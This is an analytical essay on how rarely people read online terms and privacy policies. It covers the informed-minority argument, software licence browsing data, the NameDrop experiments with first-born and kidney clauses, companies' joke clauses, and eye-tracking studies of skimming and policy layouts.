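Schwartz and Wilde made the classic statement of the informed-minority argument in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). They argued that a consumer who knows nothing can still get a good deal if other people's shopping has forced every seller to offer one. For this reason, they thought lawmakers at the time were asking the wrong question when they asked whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well.

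Schwartz and Wilde start from the observation that some consumers compare several shops, while others buy at the first one they enter. In mass markets, a seller cannot cheaply tell the two groups apart, and writing a separate contract for each would cost too much. A seller who wants the careful shoppers therefore has to offer everyone the same deal. Schwartz and Wilde also assume that both groups want much the same things, since a contract that suits one might otherwise not suit the other. Their only support for this assumption was the lack of any reason to think the groups differ. The argument also requires enough careful shoppers for sellers to mind losing them.

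How many is enough depends on what a seller gains by exploiting everyone else. Schwartz and Wilde give an example about clothes dryers. Suppose a dryer costs a shop $200 to supply, before fixed costs such as rent. Competing shops charge $400, and no customer would pay more than $500. A shop that raises its price to $500 makes $300 on each dryer instead of $200, but loses every customer who compares prices. If a third of customers compare, the shop sells two dryers where it used to sell three, and makes $600 either way. If more than a third compare, raising the price loses money. In general:

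share of comparing customers needed = 1 − (competitive price − unit cost) ÷ (highest price customers would pay − unit cost)

With the dryer figures, this is 1 − 200/300, or one third. Schwartz and Wilde cite a survey in which 35% of people buying major appliances had visited at least two shops, so they thought a real market could plausibly meet the condition.

The example is about prices, though, and a price is much easier to compare than a contract. Schwartz and Wilde accept that some people who compare prices will ignore the terms. For a clause hidden in fine print and legal language, they propose that regulators presume a market failure if more than a third of the comparing shoppers are unaware of terms. If a third of all buyers compare prices and two thirds of those also look at terms, the informed minority is about 22% of buyers. In a footnote, Bakos and colleagues interpret the passage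 as requiring only a third of the comparing shoppers to be aware of terms, which would be 11% of buyers. Elsewhere they put the requirement at 20% to 30%.

The software market falls short of all these thresholds. The highest rate for paid software was 0.17%. One third is about 200 times that rate, and 11% is more than 60 times it. The senator who championed America's Truth in Lending Act guessed much earlier that 10% of consumers could police a market if they were attentive to costs, and the rate among software shoppers was far below that too.

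None of these percentages holds for every market. The one third follows from invented prices, and other prices would give a different answer. Schwartz and Wilde themselves became more cautious. *Imperfect Information and Monopolistic Competition* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1981) reviewed models of this kind and concluded that many rest on assumptions too strong to guide policy. A fairer test of the argument would use the software industry's own costs.

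### What a reader is worth to a seller

Bakos and colleagues tried to test whether a seller would promise maintenance and support, a term that buyers care about, just to keep the customers who read the agreement. Among 520 programs whose makers sold support separately, a year of it cost 26% of the program's price on average, with a median of 20%. Because the price a company charges for support differs from what it spends on it, they used 20% of the program's price as a rough estimate of the seller's cost.

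If an extra copy of the program costs nothing to supply and everyone who reads the agreement refuses to buy without support, a seller who offers support keeps those readers as customers but receives only 80% of the revenue from each customer. Offering support therefore pays only if readers make up more than 20% of customers, which is over 100 times the share who opened the agreement.

The checkout figures lead to the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. Six of the 3,534 buyers opened the agreement. A seller with bad terms would lose at most those six, or 0.17% of sales, so a better term is worth offering only if it costs less than 0.17% of the price. The median price of the companies' main products was about $64. If one company had sold all 3,534 buyers a $64 program, losing the six readers would have cost it $384, while providing support to every buyer would have cost about $45,000.

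The calculation favours the informed-minority argument, because it assumes that every reader understands the agreement and rejects a bad one. Its weakness is that it is based on support, which is among the most expensive promises a software company can make. Bakos and colleagues concede that a fairer clause on where to settle disputes could cost as little as 0.1% of the price. In theory, one reader in 1,000 could be enough to improve such a clause, though they doubt that any company would rewrite a contract for so few customers.

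### Reputation instead of readers

Sellers don't always write the harshest terms the law allows, although that might be expected if readers have no influence. Bakos and colleagues cite earlier work by Marotta-Wurgler on 647 licence agreements, nearly all of which were harsher on buyers than the rules that would apply without a contract. Yet about three quarters of the companies promised some free support, most often for a year. By the calculation above, they could not have made these promises to win over buyers who read the terms.

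Reputation may be one reason, since a company that treats customers badly gets complaints and loses future sales even if nobody read the contract beforehand. Some companies also keep a harsh contract to use against the occasional dishonest customer and treat everyone else better than it requires. A company may well advertise support outside the contract, too, because it is a selling point.

Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test any of this with their data, but they give an example. In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage. A consumer protection website noticed, the national press took up the story, and Facebook changed the terms again. One reader can be enough to protect the others if that reader has an audience. But newspapers have little interest in the contracts of hundreds of small software companies, so this protection is weakest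 for the companies whose reputations buyers know least about.

Buyers could also learn about contract terms from reviews. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular websites that might carry such information, including *Consumer Reports* and *Wired News*. In 148,552 visits to the software companies, they found only three shoppers who had looked at anything about licence agreements. Two of them had downloaded a program that analyses agreements, and the third had looked at a spoof. The records would not show word of mouth, but probably few people discuss licence agreements with their friends.

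Even Alan Schwartz, who co-wrote the 1979 argument, has since modified it. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), which he also co-wrote, cites the browsing study as evidence of how few people read contracts online.

### Putting the agreement in plain view

Marotta-Wurgler (2012) found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying licence agreements more prominently made little difference to how many shoppers read them. She used browsing records of 47,399 households that visited 81 software retailers, some of which displayed their agreements much more prominently than others.

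She also found that people who opened a one-sided agreement were as likely to buy as people who opened a fair one. This further undermines the informed-minority argument, because readers put pressure on sellers only if bad terms stop them from buying. However, the finding must come from a small number of readers, because so few people open agreements. The same result would also be expected if most readers left after half a minute, before reaching the clauses that make an agreement one-sided.

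The comparison is limited because the retailers chose how to display their agreements, and those with prominent agreements may have differed in other ways that affected reading. It also mostly compares links and layouts, so it provides less evidence about what happens when a site shows the text by default.

Browsing records this detailed are rare, and the main ones are now almost 20 years old. In 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team looked for similar field studies of how often people open privacy policies and found none. More recent field data concern cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to let a website track them. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) varied these banners at random and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time, even when the design did not push them to. When a banner put some options behind extra clicks, people shifted strongly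 towards those that were easier to reach.

A single click therefore matters a great deal for cookies, yet removing obstacles did little to get shoppers to open licence agreements. This is probably because choosing a cookie setting takes only a second or two once the option is visible, whereas a shopper who opens a licence agreement still has nearly ten minutes of reading to do. Bakos and colleagues similarly concluded in 2014 that the main obstacle is reading and understanding the terms, since finding them online is easy.

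## Experiments with absurd clauses

Browsing records show how few people open a contract, but not what those people notice in it. Some researchers have tested this by planting absurd clauses. The best-known tests are two experiments by Jonathan Obar of York University in Toronto and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch of the University of Connecticut, who invited people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Companies have also hidden jokes and prizes in their real terms, mostly for publicity.

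### Students and a first-born child

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested 543 undergraduates using a fake social network called NameDrop. According to Sophos News' *Users sign away their firstborns on fake social network*, the students came from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States, and the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop. The students thought they were helping evaluate the site before its launch and had to sign up to do so. The researchers adapted NameDrop's privacy policy (7,977 words) and terms of service (4,316 words) from LinkedIn's.

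The sign-up page offered a "quick join" clickwrap for the privacy policy, and 399 students (73.5%, though the study gives 74%) used it. The other 144 had the policy open for an average of 73 seconds according to the study's abstract, or 76 seconds according to the researchers' later summary. At 238 words a minute, a student could read about 290 words in 73 seconds or 300 in 76, less than 4% of the policy either way. The median time was 14 seconds, enough to read 56 words, or 0.7% of the policy.

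All 543 students then saw the terms of service, which had no quick-join option. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The median was again 14 seconds, long enough to read 1.3% of the text. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* reports that 86% of the students spent less than a minute on the terms. Consumerist's *Study* (2016) is wrong that the 399 students who used quick join skipped all the fine print, because they also saw the terms, which contained both planted clauses.

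One clause let NameDrop share users' data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency. The clause contained a warning that this could affect users' chances of getting a job, a bank loan or a university place. The other required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to NameDrop, and anyone without children would stay bound by it until 2050.

Afterwards the researchers asked the students an open question about any concerns they had. Nine students mentioned the child and 11 mentioned data sharing, but only one of the 11 named the NSA. These answers are the basis for the study's best-known result, that 98% of the students missed the planted clauses. That figure is right for each clause separately, but if no student mentioned both, 20 students (3.7%) raised at least one.

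Many reports presented the 98% figure as the share of people who agreed to the clauses. Consumerist reported in its headline that 98% of people signed away their first-born, and UConn Today wrote that 98% of the students agreed to both clauses without raising concerns. But only 93% of the students accepted the terms of service, so 98% cannot have agreed to anything in them. The 98% are the students who did not mention a clause, including some who refused the terms. About 38 students refused, roughly four times as many as mentioned the first-born clause.

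The students' comments suggest that they saw the documents as an obstacle. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner that shares the study's title, reports that the vast majority of students praised the quick-join option. One student called it a hassle to face pages of boring text when the site offered "something much more interesting". The study also found that students who felt overloaded by information were less likely to read terms of service.

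### Adults over 50 and a kidney

Students are used to joining social networks and may be unusually careless about it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch therefore repeated the experiment in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 to 86, recruited and paid through an online survey panel. They published the results in 2022. The participants' average age was just under 59 and three-quarters were women, so they do not represent older Americans in general.

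The researchers replaced the photographs of young people on NameDrop's front page with photographs of older people. They also replaced the child clause, after feedback that it did not suit the age group. The new clause, in the payment section of the terms, required every user to give NameDrop a kidney, with surgery within six months at the user's expense. Users who could not spare a kidney would have to give up another body part, such as a hand, a foot or an eyeball. The privacy policy contained two more planted clauses. One repeated the warning about the NSA and data sharing, and the other let NameDrop switch on the camera or microphone of a user's device at any time without further notice.

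The table compares the two groups. It calculates the share read from the median time at 238 words a minute.

| | Students | Adults over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Length of the privacy policy | 7,977 words | 7,727 words |
| Median time on it, among those who opened it | 14 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Share read | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
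| Length of the terms of service | 4,316 words | 4,741 words |
| Median time on them | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Share read | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the child or the kidney | 9 (1.7%) | 4 (0.8%) |

The older adults kept both documents open for longer, but not nearly long enough to read them. Even at 300 words a minute, the median participant could have read only 1.6% of the privacy policy and 3.3% of the terms. The kidney clause is about 130 words long and takes roughly 32 seconds to read. A typical participant therefore had time to read it only if they went straight to it and read nothing else.

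Of the 112 people who opened the privacy policy, five kept it open for at least five minutes, including one who kept it open for 27. Thirty-seven people kept the terms open for at least five minutes. The longest time was almost 21 minutes, long enough to read the whole text.

The share of people who opened the privacy policy, 22.4%, is high compared with other studies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a 2011 experiment by Groom and Calo in which none of 120 people clicked the policy link on a fake search engine. Among software shoppers, only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. The design of NameDrop's sign-up page may explain the difference. Participants had to choose between two buttons, "Sign Up!" and "Click here to read NameDrop's privacy policy". Real sites usually make the button for joining much more prominent than the link to the policy, so the share of people who would open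 a policy elsewhere is probably lower.

The 91.4% who accepted the privacy policy include all 388 people who chose "Sign Up!" and never saw it, so the high overall acceptance rate comes mostly from people who had not seen the policy. Of the 112 who opened it, 43 (38%) refused it. The figures for the students imply that about one in nine of those who opened the policy refused it. People who open a policy may be warier to begin with, so this does not show that opening it changed their minds.

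Only one participant mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA. These results are weak evidence about attention to the text, because more than three-quarters of the participants never had the clauses on their screens. The kidney clause is a better test, since all 500 people had to go through the page that contained it.

### Claimed and recorded reading times

In the same survey, participants claimed that when they sign up for real social networks, they spend more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram, around 15 on those of Twitter and YouTube, and 12 to 13 on terms of service.

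The people who opened NameDrop's privacy policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it, less than a thirteenth of the 16 minutes claimed. If the people who skipped the policy are counted as spending zero seconds, the average for all 500 participants falls to about 16 seconds, a sixtieth of the claimed time. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 81 seconds on them, about a ninth of the time claimed.

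Part of the gap between reported and measured reading times may reflect a real difference in behaviour. NameDrop was an unknown site in a survey, and people might read more carefully when they are about to give a company their photographs and messages. A few very high answers can also raise the average reported time. But software shoppers who opened real licence agreements kept them open for a median of 29 seconds, so short times are not limited to an invented site. Most of the gap probably comes from poor memory and embarrassment, as Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch suggest.

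The researchers also compared how many people skipped the policy with how many said they usually do. When asked whether they often click "join" without reading terms of service, 33% of participants said they often do, and another 15% said sometimes. Excluding the 73 people whose answers were unclear, 57% said often or sometimes, while 77.6% skipped NameDrop's policy. These figures contradict each other less clearly than the reading times do, because someone who sometimes skips can truthfully say so and skip this time, and because the question was about terms of service while the button skipped a privacy policy.

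Some participants must nevertheless have acted differently from how they described themselves. In their answers, 185 people indicated that they skip neither often nor sometimes, and one participant wrote, "I read everything before I join." Only 112 people in the whole sample opened the privacy policy, so at least 73 of those 185 skipped it.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch treat both gaps as examples of the privacy paradox, the observation that people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. The reading times are weak evidence for that. Someone who overstates how long they read is misreporting a habit, which is different from giving away something they claim to value. People can care a great deal about their data and still think that reading 7,727 words is a poor way to protect it.

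### Accepting a clause and missing it

In the second experiment, 417 older adults (83.4%) agreed to give up a kidney and 83 refused. The answers to the open question do not support the conclusion that those who agreed didn't notice the clause, or that those who refused did.

Only four people mentioned the kidney. Even if all four refused the terms, 79 others refused without mentioning it. Some of them may have disliked the look of the site or had no use for another social network. The researchers point out that NameDrop, which resembled LinkedIn, may not have interested people of this age. Others may refuse terms on principle when they can do so in a survey. Of the 146 participants who expressed some concern about the documents, 43 raised privacy or the handling of data, mostly in general terms, and 39 complained about the length, which they could see without reading the documents.

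The recorded times also suggest that refusing the terms had little to do with reading them. Older adults who refused spent about as long on the terms as those who accepted. The published statistics imply a difference of roughly five seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

Among the students, by contrast, those who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. The overall average was 51 seconds, so the refusers averaged about two and a quarter minutes and the others about 45 seconds. Some of the refusers may therefore have found something they objected to. But two and a quarter minutes is enough to read only about an eighth of the text, and only about 38 students refused, so a few slow readers could account for much of the difference. A gap that large would very probably have shown up in the second experiment, which had more than twice as many refusals.

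Neither experiment had a control group, which makes the refusals hard to interpret. The researchers could have given half the participants the same terms without the planted clause and compared the two refusal rates. If, for example, 14% had refused the ordinary terms and 16.6% had refused the terms with the kidney clause, the clause would have put off about 2.6% of participants. Without that comparison, the number of people who refused because of the clause could be anything from almost none to all 83.

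People could also notice a planted clause and accept it anyway. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that participants knew they were in an academic study and may have trusted the university not to harm them. The students had even more reason to trust the site because their own university had apparently vouched for it. The older adults were also told in their instructions that they could have their accounts deleted after the review. Anyone who noticed the kidney clause would also have known that no court would enforce it, so agreeing to it carried no real risk.

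The researchers reply that in ordinary life people also accept policies because they trust others, such as friends or colleagues. Universities themselves ask people to accept email and teaching software that can threaten their privacy. This is a fair answer to the claim that the experiment was unrealistic, but it does not help to distinguish people who missed the clause from people who saw it and felt safe.

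The law professor Jeff Sovern writes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that every student in the first study signed up, including the nine who objected to the child clause. Sovern was commenting on a draft, and his claim does not match the published acceptance rate of 93%. The nine may have been among the 7% who refused.

A third possibility is that people noticed a clause and did not mention it. Participants were asked to describe "any concerns" they had with the documents, but were not asked whether they had seen anything strange, and 354 of the 500 older adults expressed no concern at all. Many people on paid survey panels write as little as they can. They could easily leave out the data-sharing clause, because they may assume that every social network gives data to the authorities. The kidney clause is harder to leave out, but anyone who took it for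 a joke would have had no concern to report.

Two people coded the answers, and they agreed at least 98% of the time in a test on 100 answers. This is weaker evidence of accurate coding than it seems, because hardly anyone mentioned the planted clauses, and two coders who never recorded a mention of the kidney would also agree every time. Still, the coding is probably fine, since a mention of a kidney is easy to recognise, and the weak point is the question participants were asked.

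The time people spent on the page provides a check that does not depend on what they chose to write. Of the older adults, 360 (72%) spent a minute or less on the terms. A person can read about 5% of the text in a minute, and the kidney clause was in the third section, which nobody reading from the top at an ordinary speed would have reached by then. A person who scrolled could have landed on it by luck, but someone who stopped at a random place and read for 32 seconds would have seen part of the clause only about one time in 20. Nearly all of these 360 people must therefore have missed it, whatever they thought of the university or the law.

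It is less certain whether the other 140 people missed the clause. Some may have spent the time on something else, and others may have found the clause and not mentioned it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that at least two-thirds of the older adults missed the kidney clause, and probably a much larger share. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch conclude that 99.2% likely did not notice it, which counts everyone who did not mention the clause as unaware of it. The same check gives a higher minimum for the students, since only 14% of them spent a minute or more on the terms.

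A better test would show participants a list of clauses afterwards, including the planted clause and some that were not in the document, and ask which ones the document contained. People who had noticed the kidney clause but thought it was a joke would then count as having noticed it. Answers about the absent clauses would provide a measure of guessing. The list would have to come after the open question so that it didn't reveal the planted clause.

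Refusing a whole contract also doesn't show which part a person objected to. An AI agent's permission prompts each request approval for a single action, so when researchers plant a harmful command among them, a refusal shows which action the person objected to.

Despite these weaknesses, the experiments support the conclusion that consent to terms as a whole is very weak evidence that a person knew of an ordinary harmful clause in them. Hardly anyone brought up the demand for a kidney or a child, which is about as conspicuous as a clause can be. In the second experiment, even refusing the terms was weak evidence that a person had noticed the absurd clause. A clause that let a company sell people's location would be harder to spot, because it would look like the text around it.

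### Souls, children and free Wi-Fi

Companies have planted absurd clauses in contracts that real customers accepted, which removes the worry that people behave differently in a university study. But the companies measured the results much less carefully than university researchers did.

The British video game retailer GameStation changed its online terms so that customers who placed an order on 1 April 2010 gave it the right to claim "for now and for ever more, your immortal soul". Out-Law News' *Nobody reads terms and conditions* (2010) quotes the clause, which allowed GameStation to serve notice of its claim in letters of fire six feet high. Customers who objected could click a link in the clause to reach a page that explained the joke, congratulated them and offered a £5 voucher. According to a company spokesman, 7,500 people bought something and none of them clicked the link.

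Another version of the result, in which some customers did opt out, has also spread. bit-tech's *GameStation* reports that 88% of customers did not read the clause and that the other 12% opted out and received the voucher. If the 7,500 buyers were the 88%, about 1,000 more people must have opted out, costing GameStation about £5,000 in vouchers.

The 88% almost certainly comes from somewhere else. Skinner (2010), in *Your soul is mine*, reproduces a GameStation press release in which the company presents the 88% as the finding that led it to plan the stunt. It had found that more than 88% of the British public do not read a website's terms before they buy. Out-Law News likewise attributes the 12% to earlier research. Somebody probably took the result of the earlier research for the result of the stunt. (Skinner adds a third figure, that 90% of customers agreed without reading, which may be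 the 88% rounded up.)

The spokesman's version is more believable, but it does not support the company's claim that nobody read the terms. Out-Law News says the voucher appeared only on the page behind the link, so a customer who read the clause and recognized it as an April Fools' joke had no reason to click. GameStation counted only the readers who opted out.

Even so, a result of zero is not surprising. If GameStation's customers opened the terms as rarely as software shoppers opened licence agreements, 8 to 15 of the 7,500 would have opened them, and most of those would have left within half a minute. A few could have seen the clause without clicking, and the company would still have reported that nobody noticed.

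In 2014, researchers working for the security company F-Secure tried something similar with a free Wi-Fi hotspot in a café in Canada Square, in a London financial district. "For a bit of fun", the company added a "Herod clause" to the terms, named after the biblical king who had infants killed. F-Secure's *Tainted Love* (2014) says that users agreed to "render up their eldest child for the duration of eternity", and that six people signed up. F-Secure's *Terms of Service* (2014), a blog post published soon afterwards, gives different wording, under which users give up their first-born child whenever the company asks, or their "most beloved pet" if they have no children.

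These accounts don't establish what share of people accepted the clause. Dearden (2014), in *Londoners agree to give up first-born child in exchange for free internet*, reports that 33 people tried to connect within half an hour and that six of them agreed to the clause. The 33 probably belong to a different test from the six, so the figures don't show that most people read the terms and walked away. F-Secure describes the café experiment as earlier than, and separate from, the one in which more than 250 people or devices connected to a hotspot in 30 minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wi-Fi Security Shame as Londoners Hand Over Data*, most of the 250 devices had probably connected automatically, and 33 people searched the web or sent data.

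Six people accepted the terms, but there is no record of how many saw them, how long they looked at them or how many refused, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Dearden notes that F-Secure also used the experiment to advertise Freedome, its product for protecting connections on public networks.

Stunts like these show that a company can put an absurd clause into a real contract and still have customers. They can't show how many people read contracts, because the company records only clicks and purchases and never asks anyone what they saw. The public also hears about them selectively, since a retailer whose customers had all spotted the joke would have had little reason to issue a press release.

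A hidden prize is a better test, because a reader who notices it has a reason to respond. PC Pitstop, which made software to improve computer performance, offered money in its licence agreement to anyone who emailed an address given there. Out-Law News reports that the first claim, for $1,000, came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

One claim in 3,000 downloads is a rate of 0.03%, but one claim is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The result is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 800, which is within the range found for software shoppers who open the agreement. Some people may have read the offer and suspected a trick, or meant to write and forgotten. Others may have downloaded the program and never installed it, or downloaded it twice. The share of users who read as far as the offer was therefore probably higher than 0.03%. It is unlikely to have been large, since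 for four months nobody sent an email that could have earned them money.

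## What eye tracking shows about skimming

Unlike time on page, eye tracking can show which parts of a document a person looked at. One eye-tracking experiment is the main evidence for the more hopeful view that people read a privacy policy when a website shows them the text.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking, typically 50 to 120 times a second. Software then divides the recording into rests, called fixations, and the jumps between them, called saccades. What counts as a fixation is partly a convention. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) counted one when the gaze stayed within 20 pixels for at least 40 milliseconds.

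Researchers usually mark out parts of the text, such as paragraphs, as areas of interest. They count the fixations in each area and measure the dwell time, which is the total time the eyes spent there. The recording also shows the order in which a person visited the areas and which ones they skipped.

In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) used eye tracking to test how skimming differs from reading. They gave 60 Swedish speakers one-page texts of 146 words, with instructions to read normally, read thoroughly, skim or check the spelling. When skimming, people made longer eye jumps and shorter fixations, skipped more words and understood less than in normal reading. When reading thoroughly, they took longer, reread more and understood more.

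The people who checked the spelling skipped fewer words than normal readers, looked at the text for longer and took more time overall, yet they scored lower on comprehension. On most measures, their records would look like those of very careful readers. Dwell time is better evidence of reading than time on page because it excludes time spent looking away, but it still cannot show what a person took in.

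Understanding a permission request does not always change how people respond to it. Javed and Shehab (2017) tested a way of making people look at the permissions an app requested. These people looked at the text more and identified the permissions better than people who were not made to look, but they were not significantly more likely to refuse a dangerous permission.

### How skimmers choose what to look at

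Duggan and Payne studied skimming with two articles of about 3,200 words adapted from *Scientific American*, each split into 11 pages. Students had a little over five minutes to skim an article before a test. Reading the whole article in that time would have required 600 words a minute, and at 238 words a minute they could read about 40% of it.

The students spent more time on early pages, on paragraphs near the top of a page, and on the first half of each paragraph. Nearly all of them went through the pages in order.

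Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing, or settling for what is good enough instead of looking for the best. On this account, a reader stays with a paragraph as long as it supplies useful information fast enough, then jumps to the next one. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne also found that when people have less time to study a set of texts, they spend more of it on the easier ones. If the same holds for policies, people will leave dense legal passages soonest.

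Duggan and Payne tested whether skimmers pick the right parts by asking the students to judge 54 statements as true or false. Some statements concerned ideas that other students had rated as important to the article, some concerned minor details, and some required an inference. For comparison, each student also read half of the other article at normal speed, in about the same time.

In the first experiment, skimmers did better on the important ideas than people who had read half the text, but no better on details or inferences. In the second, the comparison group read the first or second half of every paragraph, and the skimmers' advantage nearly disappeared. Duggan and Payne concluded that skimming may work mainly because it spreads attention across the whole document, not because skimmers are good at spotting what matters.

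In a later analysis of the same eye movements, *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne (2011) report that readers did direct their attention to the most important information and that this improved their memory of the text. This and the earlier conclusion can both be true if skimmers have some ability to find the important parts but gain little from it compared with sampling every paragraph.

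Even the more favourable conclusion gives little reason to think that skimming works for contracts. In these experiments, "important" meant important to the general meaning of the article. By that standard, a sentence that lets a company sell its users' location data is a minor detail, because the policy would mean much the same without it, and skimming gave no reliable advantage on details. Magazine articles also tend to start with their main points, whereas a harmful clause can be anywhere in a policy. The students also had an incentive to take in what they read, because they knew they would be tested.

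Skimming can also leave people with false confidence. In two of Duggan and Payne's four experiments, students who had skimmed were more inclined to judge statements true, whether or not they were. People who skim a privacy policy may similarly assume it says whatever sounds plausible.

### Showing the policy or linking to it

The hopeful view is based on an experiment that Nili Steinfeld ran in 2013 and reported in *I agree to the terms and conditions* (2016). Steinfeld tracked participants' eyes as they dealt with a 451-word privacy policy. One group saw the policy on the screen with a box for agreeing to it. The other saw only the box and a link to the policy.

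Of the 64 people in the link group, 13 (20.3%) opened the policy, and they mostly skimmed it. The other 51 ticked the box without opening it. With a group this small, the result is consistent with a true access rate from about 12% to 32%. The rate is close to the 22.4% who opened NameDrop's policy in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's second experiment.

The people who saw the policy by default spent close to a minute on it, and Steinfeld describes them as reading it quite carefully. But the policy is 451 words long and takes 1 minute and 54 seconds to read at 238 words a minute. In one minute, a person could read 53% of it at that speed, or 67% at 300 words a minute. Few people read fast enough to finish it in a minute.

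The one-minute average may include both people who read the whole policy and people who quickly gave up. It would be the same if half the group read for 114 seconds and the other half stopped after six. Some participants may well have read every word, although the group as a whole did not. "Quite carefully" is a fair description only by comparison with the link group, most of whom never saw the text.

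Being recorded may also have made people read more. *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* reports that people look at things in more socially acceptable ways when they know a camera is tracking their eyes.

Online research suggests that the laboratory setting led Steinfeld's participants to read for longer. *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* describes a small online test in which 38 people saw consent forms of 481 or 554 words. They spent an average of 26 seconds on the form, less than half as long as Steinfeld's participants spent on a slightly shorter text. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and people may care less about a study's consent form than about a privacy policy.

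The researchers also tested recall in a larger sample. Some of the forms included a policy on sharing the study's data openly. Of the people whose form included this policy, 36.7% recalled it, as did 34% of those whose form did not. Including the policy therefore made almost no difference to what people believed they had agreed to.

### A notice of 55 words

People skim shorter texts less. *Bolder is Better* tested 2,274 participants from a German survey panel online, without eye tracking. They tried an invented fitness app and gave feedback on it, without knowing that the study was about privacy. The app had a privacy notice of 54 or 55 words. Some participants saw a version in which the app, for example, recorded their activity through the microphone and kept recording after they closed it. Others saw a harmless version.

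Of 652 people, 16 (2.5%) opened the notice when it was behind a link. When it was shown on its own screen, people spent an estimated 7.8 seconds on the harmless version and 11.2 seconds on the intrusive one. Reading the full notice takes about 14 seconds at 238 words a minute, so the average participant had time to read between 57% and 81% of it.

In another version, the researchers split the notice into four parts and put each at the bottom of the screen describing the matching feature. People spent only two to three seconds on all four parts combined, although the researchers had expected them to pay more attention to information shown in context. The dedicated screen probably worked better because it gave people nothing else to look at.

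Afterwards, participants answered eight questions about what the app did with their data. A control group answered without seeing a notice, to measure guessing. People who had seen the notice on its own screen got 2.2 more answers right than the control group, compared with 1.1 more for the split notice and 0.1 more for the link. The researchers' figures imply that people who saw the 55-word, plain-language notice on its own screen got a little over four of the eight questions right minutes later.

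People who saw the intrusive version of the notice on its own screen also rated their intention to use the app about one point lower on a six-point scale than the control group did. Those who only had a link were as willing to use the app as people who had no notice. This difference is better evidence of informed choice than reading time is, although nobody had to give up a real app or hand over real data.

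These results probably overstate how much ordinary users would read, because the researchers excluded the people most likely to have skipped the notice. Of the 2,844 people who began the survey, they removed 442 who finished in under 160 seconds or failed an attention check.

### Three layouts of the same policy

Most companies cannot fit their policies into 55 words, so many divide them into sections. Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tested whether this helps. They combined the policies of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat into a single policy of about 2,000 words and showed it in three layouts: continuous text, collapsible sections with only their titles showing, and collapsible sections with one-sentence previews.

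The 48 participants were recruited through an American university. Their average age was 21, and 41 were women. They believed they were testing a new social media site. After a mock sign-up, they were shown the policy while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Only 15 to 17 participants saw each layout, so the experiment could detect only large differences between layouts.

Mean dwell time was 8.0 seconds for the continuous text, 6.2 for the sections with previews and 5.9 for the sections with titles only. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether these times cover the whole policy or each of the nine areas they marked in it. The latter seems more likely, because the significance levels they report for correlations with dwell time fit about 400 observations, and only 48 people took part. If so, people looked at the whole policy for roughly 53 to 72 seconds, long enough to read 10% to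 14% of it. If the times are for the whole policy, people read at most 2%.

The comparison between the two collapsible layouts is also unclear. On average, people spent slightly more time on the layout with previews, but according to the reported statistical test, they spent significantly less. The labels in the test may have been swapped, since people using the layout with titles only also skipped more sections.

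People reading continuous text generally started at the top and worked down, paying less attention as they went. *Disconsent forms*, an eye-tracking study of 114 people at an Irish college, found a similar decline from page to page in a study's information sheet, on which participants spent 47 seconds in total. With titles only, Xiao and colleagues' participants jumped around and often skipped sections. With the previews, they read in a more orderly way and skipped less.

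Section headings matter more when people read nothing else. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) argues that a heading such as "Your California Privacy Rights" leads readers outside California to skip the section, so they miss anything disclosed only there. This is an inference from earlier research on how people search for information, but it is consistent with the skipping that Xiao and colleagues recorded.

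Collapsible sections also make people click to reach the text, which can make skimming less effective. In Duggan and Payne's last two experiments, students skimmed articles laid out like websites. When links let them move easily between pages, they remembered the important ideas better than people who had read half the text. They lost this advantage when they had to go back up through a menu.

Layout made no significant difference to understanding in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Participants answered 63% of the questions correctly overall, with 87.5% answering correctly about personalised advertising and 27.1% about two-factor authentication, an extra security check at login. Many people already know that social networks personalise their advertising, so many may have answered that question correctly without relying on the policy. The experiment had no control group that answered the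 questions without seeing the policy, so we can't tell how much of the 63% came from reading it.

Longer dwell time was moderately correlated with more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.33, and accounted for about 11% of the variance in accuracy. This correlation may overstate the effect of reading, because people who already care about privacy may both look longer and know more. If the analysis used several observations from each person, its significance level also overstates the strength of the evidence.

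People could not tell how well they had read. Participants rated their own carefulness at around 5 out of 10 whichever layout they had, even though they used the layouts very differently. They were most satisfied with the titles-only layout, where their reading was most fragmented. A company that chose the layout users liked most would therefore have picked one that encouraged skipping.

Colour directs attention more precisely. Hsieh and Hsu (2016), in *How do software users read software installation agreements?*, tracked the eyes of 28 people in Taiwan. In ordinary agreements, 87.5% started at the top left. When the researchers printed keywords in red, 63.9% looked at some of those first. Whether this helps readers depends on who chooses the keywords. Hsieh and Hsu suggest that companies highlight the terms users tend to break, to reduce software piracy, which would help the seller more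 than a buyer looking for a harmful clause.

### About a minute, whatever the length

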